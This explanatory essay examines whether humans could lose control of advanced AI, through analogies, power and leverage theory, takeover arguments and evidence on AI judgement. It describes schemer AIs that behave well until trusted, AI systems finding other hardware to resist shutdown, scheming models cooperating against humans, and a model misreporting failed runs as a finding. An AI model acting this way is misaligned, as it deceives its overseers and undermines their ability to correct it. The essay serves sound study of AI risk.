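# Could humans lose every advantage over advanced AI? Capability gaps, leverage and loss of control

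## The comparison between adults and children

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans at most intellectual work and can act on their own for long periods. Many researchers worry that humans could lose control of such systems, and some explain the worry by comparing humans with children. Adults control children's lives, mostly without force, because they are stronger, know more, own nearly everything and have legal authority. AI systems that thought faster than people, ran as millions of copies and did most of the economy's work might gain similar control over people's lives.

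This worry dates from the start of the field. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves. He concludes that they will then have to keep power forever over systems more powerful than they are.

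### Models, weights, compute and agents

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them by hand. They start with a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are random at first, and the network's answers are wrong. The engineers feed in an example, score the answer, adjust the strengths to raise the score, and repeat this millions or billions of times. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, likens this training to hiring an employee. The company ends up with something that does the job well, but the company usually knows very little about how it works inside.

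Training sets the strengths of a model's connections. These are stored in a file as a long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, or a thousand copies of it. "Compute" usually means this hardware and the processing it does. Developers need a great deal of compute to train a leading model, and additional compute to run each copy.

Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, so even a thermostat counts. In the narrower, current sense, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a computer or other agents. For example, a plain chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an AI agent can look up the fares, fill in the forms and pay.

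An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone giving it a bad aim on purpose. Cotra gives the example of a network that learns to recognise an invented object, the "thneeb", from pictures in which every thneeb has the same shape and is red. If asked to choose between an object of the right shape in another colour and a red object of a different shape, a person will go by shape. The network will probably go by colour, because training finds that rule more easily and the rule fits every picture so far. The mistake is harmless with thneebs, but it matters more in a system that makes plans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that an AI system able to set its own subgoals would soon settle on getting more control, since control helps with other goals.

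### What adults hold and what children hold

An adult's hold over a small child rests on several separate advantages, and each has a possible counterpart between AI systems and humans.

| Advantage | Between adult and child | Possible form between AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | An adult can pick a child up and carry her out of the room | Control of robots, weapons and the machinery people live by |
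| Knowledge | An adult knows how the street, the shop and the hospital work | Expertise in every field at once |
| Foresight | An adult can see where a choice leads in a year's time | Better plans and forecasts than any human team |
| Money | An adult earns and owns; a child has pocket money | Doing most of the work that earns money, or holding the assets |
| Legal standing | An adult signs the contracts and picks the school | Authority that people delegate, or rights that the law grants |
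| Command of information | An adult decides what a child hears | Running the channels through which people learn what is going on |
| Ability to organise | Parents, teachers and police can talk to one another and agree | Many copies of one model working to one plan |

The comparison between adults and children may understate the gap between humans and advanced AI. An advanced AI might think a thousand times faster than a human and make copies of itself, but adults have neither advantage over children.

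Children still have some protection, starting with their parents' affection. A column from the Association for Psychological Science describes human young as exceptionally needy, dependent on caregivers for food and for help with learning, and describes care as central to what makes people human. A baby's crying gets results because the parent already cares about the baby. Other adults, such as a teacher, doctor, grandmother or judge, can step in when a parent is cruel or raids a child's inheritance, and the law often requires it. Children also grow up, and after about eighteen years they can vote, earn a wage and remember how their parents behaved, while the parents may want help in old age.

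Adults provide most of this protection. A four-year-old cannot dismiss a guardian or brief a lawyer, so another adult has to do it for her. If humans were in the child's position relative to advanced AI, it is not obvious who could act on their behalf.

### Cotra's heir and Hinton's sweets

Cotra, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and is now at the evaluation group METR, published her version on 21 September 2021 as a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. She asked readers to imagine that they are eight years old and their parents have left them a company worth $1 trillion, with no trusted adult to guide them. The child has to hire an adult to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would, even when to go to the dentist. There are no CVs or references to check. Because the fortune is so large, many people apply. Some are "saints",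 who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the child's instructions. The rest are "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

An eight-year-old could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but he cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. If he picked the candidate whose decisions were closest to his own, a trillion-dollar company would be run on an eight-year-old's judgement. In a trial period, both the sycophant and the schemer would behave well, the sycophant because he only wants to please the child and the schemer because he is waiting until he has the job. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that by the time the heir grows up and sees his error, he will be penniless and powerless to reverse it.

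In her analogy, the child is a human trying to train a powerful model, and the interviews are the training process, in which developers mostly judge a model by its outward behaviour. She retold the story in 2023 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a passage from that retelling in which the boy has no adult allies and needs someone to keep the company safe until he can take over himself.

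Hinton used younger children and a cruder trick. In *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts it will take over the world*, an interview for the British radio station LBC dated 30 January 2025, he discussed AI systems cleverer than people with the presenter Andrew Marr. He said it would not be very difficult to persuade a group of three-year-olds to cede power: "You just tell them you get free candy for a week" (quoted in Heren, *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*). He also asked Marr how many examples he knew of more intelligent things controlled by much less intelligent ones.

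Hinton repeated the comparison that August at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, paraphrases him as warning that AI systems might control humans as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. By then Hinton had an answer to the question he had asked Marr. He gave the example of a mother controlled by her baby, and recommended that relationship as the model for AI.

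Neither story is evidence about AI. Hinton's is a remark in conversation, and Cotra says hers is not a perfect analogy and is meant to convey intuitions. In both, the children start with the power and give it away. The heir signs the employment contract himself, and the three-year-olds take the sweets. The adults' advantages in these stories are knowledge and foresight, and strength plays no part.

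### Gorillas and ants

Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers a comparison between species, known in the field as the gorilla problem. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) explains that around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans now run the planet and largely decide whether gorillas have a forest to live in. In his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell imagined gorillas holding a meeting on whether producing a smarter species had been a good idea and concluding that it had not. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, in an interview for The Diary Of A CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). According to The Next Web, he uses it in his book *Human Compatible*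 to ask whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

The weaker party can lose out even if no one wishes it harm, as gorillas can when farmers and loggers clear their forests. Gorillas also lack most of what protects a child. They will not grow up into humans, and human law protects them only as far as humans want it to.

The gap between humans and ants is even wider than the gap between adults and children. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He grants the ants the obedience that others in this debate worry about losing, then asks what they could do with it. He answers with a series of invented memoirs by the humans who serve them.

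In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. Then a disease arrives and the colonies collapse, because nobody had told the humans to study disease and the ants didn't know this was possible. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm millions of anteaters and release them next to the ants. Other humans are allowed only to give the ants information, but cannot explain infection to an ant. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they could understand physics, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light.

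Conitzer argues that a party can be formally in command and still be unable to direct what happens if it cannot conceive of the best options. He is writing about superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. He admits that the analogy is in one way "very much broken", since humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. This does not weaken his argument, which is about what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

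### Where the comparison fits and where it breaks

The comparison with children fits better than the one with ants if AI is ahead of humans but its reasoning can still be explained to them. Conitzer considers a case in which AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime's study. Humans could then still weigh in on decisions, with effort and help, just as a ten-year-old can follow the reasons for a house move if someone explains them carefully. Cotra's hiring problem fits best because it doesn't require a vast gap. It arises whenever the person checking the work cannot tell good work from work that looks good, a position already familiar to people who hire builders or surgeons.

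AI developers have tools that the child heir lacks. The heir cannot rerun an applicant's interview ten thousand times with small changes, or alter the applicant's character if he dislikes the result. Developers can do both with a model, and researchers can partly read what goes on inside one. Humans also have some influence over what AI will want because they make it, whereas children do not make the adults who look after them. In her essay, Cotra treats the extent of that influence as an open question and reports views ranging from "misalignment risk is essentially made up and incoherent" to near-certain extinction.

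Humans also start with all the property and control of the law, which makes them more like the heir in Cotra's story than an ordinary child. That position can still be weak, since the boy owns everything and loses it through people he appointed himself. But he has no allies, whereas humanity has auditors, courts, rival firms and several billion adults who know about fraud. AI Impacts lists a related objection, that people do not generally seem to lose power by possessing software far better than they are at a task, even when the software makes many "decisions" along the way. The objection is strong for programs that do one job on request, such as chess programs, and weaker for AI agents that pursue long tasks with access to money and other systems.

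Humans can choose not to build advanced AI, while gorillas had no such choice about humans and children have none about adults. But they would give up a large gain. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to bring everyone on Earth up to a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion in today's money, and he calls the momentum behind development seemingly unstoppable. A single company or country that holds back gives up its share of the gain and may not stop others from building it. So humanity as a whole has this choice far more clearly than any particular person, company or country does.

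These differences favour humans, but the others do not. A child's weakness is temporary, and adults know this, so even a selfish parent has some reason to treat the child well. Humans will keep learning, and AI may help them learn faster, but they have no equivalent of adulthood in which to catch up with AI systems that are also improving. Setting aside the possibility of altering human brains, Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that humans will remain able to understand everything important. Humans may also have little time. The heir has about ten years to learn the business, but in a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said that the interval between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less.

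Affection and outside protection are also missing unless somebody supplies them. Evolution gave parents affection for their children, but neural networks have nothing comparable by default. Another AI system might be the closest equivalent to a neighbour who watches out for a child. Cotra reports that optimists hope to reward models for exposing one another's misbehaviour. Pessimists expect that scheming models, once collectively stronger than humans, would do better by cooperating with each other.

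An adult is ahead of a three-year-old in almost everything at once, whereas AI capabilities are so uneven that Russell thinks a single scale of intelligence does not apply to them. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. Conitzer also finds it fairly realistic that AI could be vastly superior in some respects, and dangerous for that reason, while still inferior in others. Whether AI will be "the adult" therefore has to be considered separately for each advantage. The size of the lead matters as well. A parent has all the money when a child is three, but may have only some of the strength by the time a boy is fifteen and can refuse to get into the car. The questions for each advantage that adults hold over children are whether AI could come to hold it completely over humans, and whether humans would keep anything to bargain with.

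## Control, power and leverage

A capability gap is the difference between what AI systems and humans can do at a given kind of task. Such a gap does not by itself give AI systems power over humans. Chess programs, for example, beat the best human players but have no power over them. Several steps separate a capability gap from a loss of control, and people often use the word "power" for all of them.

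### Power-to, power-over and control

Philosophers distinguish power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. A hermit who builds his own house and grows his own food has a good deal of power-to but no power-over. A king may have a good deal of power-over even if he can do little for himself.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed a way to measure power-over. Suppose a man on a street corner "commands" drivers to keep to the right, and they do. He has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power. Dahl measures it as a difference between two probabilities:

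M = (probability that B does x if A acts) − (probability that B does x if A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and Dahl's power is the difference, 0.98. That figure covers only the student's holiday reading, and Dahl insists that any statement about power should specify its scope. He was writing about relations among people, so applying his measure to AI requires treating an AI system as a party that acts on others. This is reasonable for an AI agent that negotiates or hires, but hard to justify for a spreadsheet.

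Control requires more than influence. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?* gives the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A rider who can make a horse walk, trot and stop at will controls it. A stranger who can only frighten the horse influences it without controlling it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People don't control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do, and someone who plays the lottery honestly doesn't control whether they win. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Control also varies by level, so a company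 can lose control of one project and keep control of its business.

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern people's control over AI systems, which is different from control over their own lives. People could keep an off switch for every AI system and still lose control of the food supply if they no longer knew how to run it. They could also get most of what they wanted without an off switch.

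The most extreme advantage in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom uses in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let one party dominate the world. The lead must be over all rivals combined, so a party that forecasts better than everyone else does not have one if the others can still combine to stop it. According to the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, states race to build AI partly because they fear that a rival will gain such an advantage.

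### Emerson on dependence

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by giving or withholding something it needs, or by imposing a cost on it. A weak party can have a lot of it. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), explained why. He objected to studies that ranked the powerful people in a town as if power were a personal trait like height. Someone may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. He wrote it as a pair of equations:

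Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Pab is A's power over B, the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Dba is B's dependence on A. It rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what B would lose by switching. Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by experiment. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba.

He illustrated the equations with the example of two children who have only each other to play with and tend to take turns. A third child then moves in nearby and befriends the first child but not the second. The first child can now play with someone else and slowly starts to get his way, although neither of the original two has become stronger or cleverer. Molm's *The value of exchange* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this part of the theory. An actor's power over a partner rose with the value of what the actor could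 get from other partners, and this value affected power about as strongly as the availability of those partners did.

By this equation, humans have as much leverage over AI systems as those systems depend on humans. That leverage can fall to zero if the systems have no use for anything people supply, or if they can get it just as easily from machines. The equation does not include intelligence, so people could be far less capable than AI and still have leverage if they controlled something it needed, or be nearly as capable and have none. Emerson lists children among those who plainly have power over the other person in a relationship.

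Emerson's examples are mostly about benefits, but leverage can also come from threats. In *Punishment and coercion*, the sociologist Linda Molm (2010) notes that social exchange theorists excluded punishment and coercion, and argues that they didn't need to. Emerson's wording leaves room for both, since he writes that each party can help or hinder the other. If humans can shut down an AI system whose goals require it to keep running, the system depends on them not to. Humans therefore have leverage over AI systems as long as they can provide something the systems need or threaten the systems' goals.

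Dependent parties often find threats awkward to use. Molm (2010), in *The effects of coercion*, finds that people in exchange relations rarely use their power to coerce, because they fear losses, depend on the other party and hold to norms of fairness. The first two reasons would apply strongly to a country whose hospitals and banks ran on AI, so it might never dare to use an off switch even if it had one that worked.

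In Emerson's theory, the weaker party can restore the balance of power in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger party supplies, or find another supplier. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, for instance by granting it status. Or it can join with others so that the stronger party can't get what it needs elsewhere, as workers do in a union. Humans could try all four with AI by relying on it less, keeping human doctors and engineers in practice, training AI systems to care about human welfare, and acting together through law. But an AI system that depends on its developers could use the same methods. If its goals conflicted with theirs, finding other sources of hardware and electricity would make it harder for them to stop it.

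Emerson also describes how a weaker party can change its values until the stronger party's demands stop hurting, even though the imbalance of power remains the same. He suggests that this may explain some of the "painless" loss of freedom among people of low caste. So if people in an AI-run society were content, that would not show that they had kept any power.

### Bales on AI takeover

Many writers on AI takeover try to show that AI systems might soon gain vast power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks whether humans would lose power as a result. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He considers only cases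 in which AI systems actively seize power, not those in which the world simply becomes too complex for people to steer.

Disempowerment could mean three things here. The first is domination, which is being under someone's illegitimate power. Some power over others is legitimate. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but has the players' consent and works for their good. The second is incapacitation, which is losing the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. The third is disenfranchisement, which is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

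Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People might live well on Earth but have no say in nearly all of what happens. Whether to call this disempowerment depends partly on how bad one thinks it is, and Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

A simple argument for disempowerment runs as follows:

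1. When one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, very probably including humans, will lose power.

The first premise is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated, but false of power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may get rich while the patients recover, and everyone can do more than before. The reasons for believing the second premise, however, concern power-to. They rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, a general form of Hinton's point about subgoals that covers money, energy and computers as well as control. Bales takes his definition of power from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where it is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The conclusion does not follow, because "power" means domination in the first premise and power-to in the second.

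Not every argument of this kind slides between the two meanings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes the premise that some imperfectly controlled AI agents will deliberately seek power over humans, though that premise needs support of its own. Carlsmith's worry also goes beyond power-to, because the agents he describes would try to undermine human efforts to stop them.

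One of Bales's two repairs to the simple argument gives AI systems a reason to seek power over people. Human labour could be useful to them, and humans left free might shut a system down or build a competitor to it. If a system used force to get the labour or remove the threat, that would be domination. Whether it also led to incapacitation would depend on how broad the system's goals were. A system with the narrow goal of advising on one share trade in the next minute has little reason to run anyone's life. One that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, has reason to extract all the work it can and to suppress even small interference. Disenfranchisement also depends on the breadth of goals, since systems with modest aims have little use for control of a whole civilisation.

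This argument works only in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. AI systems below this range could not overpower humans. Systems above it could, but they would have little reason to rule over people because they would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this range, if the range exists. It may not exist, because any system strong enough to overpower humans might already have no use for them. AI systems might also pass through it quickly and then lose interest in humans. Uneven abilities make the range more likely to exist. For example, an AI system could be very good at hacking and persuasion but still need people to repair its power stations.

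Emerson's equations imply that an AI system in the middle range has both a motive to dominate humans and a reason to bargain with them, because it depends on them. It could gain from subduing them for their labour and could be harmed by their resistance, but that labour and resistance also give humans leverage. Above this range, the motive to dominate disappears, and humans no longer have leverage over the system. Bales notes that an AI system that gets nothing of value from humans has one less reason to avoid harming them.

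Even within the range, force may not be the best way for an AI system to get what it needs. Countries often trade for what they could try to seize, because war is destructive and the attacker may lose. Humans under attack would fight back, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled. If no single AI system had a decisive strategic advantage, humans might also ally with some systems against others. Trade would not make people safe from domination, though. Bales points to critics who see the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative as ways for rich states to exert power over others by economic means. But anyone who argues that AI would disempower humans through trade has to explain what is wrong with the economic relationship, since they can no longer point to the use of force.

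The other repair doesn't assume that an AI system wants power over humans. An AI system that builds up its power-to changes the world others live in, and may acquire land, minerals or factories that people need. One with unlimited goals might take nearly everything. Bales quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version, in which the AI could use even the atoms in human bodies for something else. This argument doesn't depend on the AI being in the middle range of capability, because a system that neither needs nor fears people can take their resources. Leverage could still matter. Bales suggests that if humans had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, even a purely self-interested AI system might leave them the Earth.

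This repair also depends heavily on the AI systems having broad goals. A few systems with modest goals would need few resources. Bales allows an exception for very large numbers of such systems, which could together use up the world's resources. The exception deserves more weight than he gives it, because companies can run a great many copies of a model, and their total demand could be large even if no copy has an unlimited goal.

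According to Bales, the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions. Some AI systems would have to pursue broad goals that humans could not shape to suit themselves and that rewarded seeking power. These systems would also have to outnumber humans and be much more capable at the relevant tasks, and humans would have to give them a good deal of power voluntarily. The repaired arguments then need the middle range, force that works better than cooperation, or gains in AI power-to that come at human expense. The worst could happen without all of these conditions being met, and might not happen even if they were. Bales finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions are right, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and takes that as a reason for scepticism about takeover.

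People can count AI systems, measure what they can do and track how much authority institutions give them. It is much harder to find out whether a system has broad goals, because a patient system with broad goals might behave like one with narrow goals while humans can still stop it. Both repairs depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems have broad goals, so this is the most important assumption to check as well as the hardest.

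### Aguirre's five requirements

The emphasis shifts from what AI might take to what humans would need to keep in Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, a paper that Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, discussed in November 2025. Aguirre argues that increasingly autonomous AI will "absorb power" where a tool would grant it. He requires five things for meaningful human control of an AI system:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing and why;
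- goal modification, so that they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- behavioural boundaries, so that there are things it will not do;
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown, so that they can stop it altogether.

The requirements support one another. An off switch is of limited use to people who cannot tell when to press it, as is an override if the system decides faster than anyone can read its decisions. Aguirre thinks superintelligence would defeat all five in practice, partly by analogy with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of his company's speed. He accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built it from formally verified parts and extended its abilities very gradually, but he says this would mean reversing current practice almost completely.

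Aguirre also keeps control separate from alignment, which roughly means giving a system goals that people would approve of. *Meaningful human control* sets out a different account of control, with two necessary conditions. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and each of its actions must be traceable to at least one person who has a moral understanding of the situation and the system's effects. A perfectly considerate AI system with no off switch could meet the first condition but fail Aguirre's test. His list is stricter about the means of control, such as an off switch, and has the advantage that people can check most of it without knowing the system's goals.

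### A child king, a passenger, a driver and an owner

Aguirre wrote his requirements for AI, but they also fit ordinary cases in which one party knows much more than another.

| Requirement | Child king with a regent | Airline passenger | Driver following satellite navigation | Owner who cannot follow the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands what the other party is doing | No | Roughly | Mostly | No |
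| Can change its goals | On paper | Not in the air | Yes | On paper |
| Can set limits | On paper | No, but aviation law does | Yes | Yes, if somebody checks |
| Can override a decision | On paper | No | Yes | Yes, if he notices it |
| Can stop it | On paper | Not before landing | Yes | Yes |

A six-year-old king holds all the formal power in his country, but the regent writes the decrees that the boy seals and the kingdom obeys. Dahl describes a company president in the same position. The president's officials carry out each new policy at once, but the head of the sales department had already proposed each one to him. Dahl determines who is in charge by looking at who acted first.

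On Emerson's account, the boy king has leverage because the regent needs the seal and cannot get it from anyone else. But the boy does not know what the seal is worth and will trade it for a pony. To use leverage, a party has to know what it holds and be willing to withhold it. The boy's position still gives him some protection, since the regent has good reason to keep him alive, at least until a younger brother can replace him.

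The rest of the king's protection comes from the court. Emerson explains authority as power backed by a coalition. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand, but if he ordered the lecturer to polish his car, they would side with the lecturer. Similarly, nobles who obey a regent acting in the king's name may turn on one who tries to take the crown. Humans whose signatures AI systems still needed would be protected in the same way, as long as somebody with real power refused to act without those signatures. That protection would weaken if AI systems replaced the officials, bankers and soldiers who required them.

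An airline passenger does worst in the table but usually gets what she wants. She cannot fly the plane, overrule the pilot or get off mid-flight. She is still in control of her journey in the sense that Chin and colleagues use, because she chose to go to Lisbon and will reliably arrive there, even though she has given up control of the details for a few hours. One passenger has little leverage over an airline with thousands of others, but together they pay its costs. The pilot is on the same plane and wants to land safely, and regulators can ground an airline that neglects safety.

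So a person can be safe without meeting any of Aguirre's requirements herself, provided that somebody else meets them for her. This is a reason not to use his list to test whether each individual is in control. The objection is weaker for humanity as a whole, because passengers can rely on regulators who understand aircraft, but if no human understood an advanced AI system, there would be no human regulator to rely on.

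A driver following satellite navigation meets all five requirements, although the device has far more information about the roads than he does. By Dahl's measure the device has a large effect on him, since he turns left where he would otherwise have gone straight. But the device doesn't benefit from this, and he can ignore it at any time. The effect would become power-over if the company behind the device started sending drivers past shops that paid for the traffic. His ability to refuse also depends on having another way to find the road. A driver who has no maps and never learned the city can still steer, but he depends on the device much more than someone who knows the way.

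A company owner who cannot follow the accounts can dismiss the manager but will struggle to know whether he should. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* summarises an argument by the military ethicist Deane Baker, who points out that people can exert control only if they know how to. The owner's power to dismiss gives him leverage over an honest manager who wants to keep the job, and over a dishonest one who thinks he might get caught. But it does not let him steer the company, because he cannot tell which instructions would increase profits and which would only make the figures look better. He can recover some control by hiring an auditor who understands the accounts and owes nothing to the manager. If only AI systems could follow the accounts, he would need one that did not share the manager's aims, and he would have to judge that without being able to read the accounts himself.

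## Better judgement and the handing over of decisions

The owner who cannot follow his accounts keeps the right to overrule his manager, but he may stop using it if the manager's decisions keep turning out better than his own. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out an argument that humanity could end up like him, in the AI Impacts entry on loss of control through inferiority. It has five steps:

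1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because better judgement will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

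In the entry's example, human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage and then a rarity. The same could happen wherever people now use judgement. Steps 1, 2 and 4 do not require any AI system to have bad aims or break a rule. On its blog, AI Impacts illustrates the argument with another child king, Henry VI, who was crowned at seven.

### How far ahead AI judgement is

Medicine allows a fairly clean test of the first step, because a solved case has a right answer. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison between doctors and MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes the test, which includes 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model called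 the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases information on request.

MAI-DxO is a layer on top of an ordinary language model. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose the next question or test and revise their hypotheses as results arrive. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

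EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The comparison on difficult cases somewhat favours the system, because a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists, and Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual doctors rather than specialist teams. The emergency cases matter more for Grace's argument because they are closer to the decisions doctors make every day, and the gap there was still 33 points. But a simulation cannot show whether patients would have recovered better. Real patients also forget symptoms and refuse biopsies. The title of Microsoft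 AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), goes beyond the evidence so far, though Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Most decisions at work have no single right answer, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, it tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the output against the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted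 it.

Some of the failures showed poor judgement in the everyday sense. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

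*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the second round, which Epoch published in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. But two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

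Epoch drops tasks that AI can do, which makes it more likely that every attempt at the remaining tasks will fail. "None met the standard" describes only those remaining tasks. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. Models do much better when success is easy to score. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

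Grace's first step is therefore already true of some skilled decisions but not yet of whole jobs. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) also raises an objection that better models would not remove, which is that the tasks that matter may not leave much room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, however clever they are. The diagnosis results suggest that the room is large in at least one field where people train for a decade. But some decisions are about what to aim for, such as whether a town should spend its money on a library or a swimming pool. An AI system could forecast the costs and the number of visitors better than the council, but that would not make it a better judge of which one the town ought to want.

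### Whether people would give the decisions away

The claim that AI will get to decide because it decides better assumes that people hand decisions to whoever makes them best. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) disputes this for the most important decisions, arguing that competition gives leaders little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. In missile guidance or share trading, a human would be too slow, so people will accept direct AI control despite the risks. A head of government deciding on an alliance has time to compare several options. She can take excellent advice from an AI system without giving up the decision, and people who have reached high office generally want to keep their authority.

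This argument is persuasive about formal authority. But if she has accepted the system's advice two hundred times in a row and regretted the few earlier times she didn't, her approval has become a habit. Dahl's company president was in that position with his head of sales. She still adds something only if she can tell good advice from bad.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate loss. Results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the pair 69%. In another on identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the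 AI system 73% and the pair 90%. The people who were good at the task seem to have known when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, but studies of chatbots have found similar problems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely higher than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

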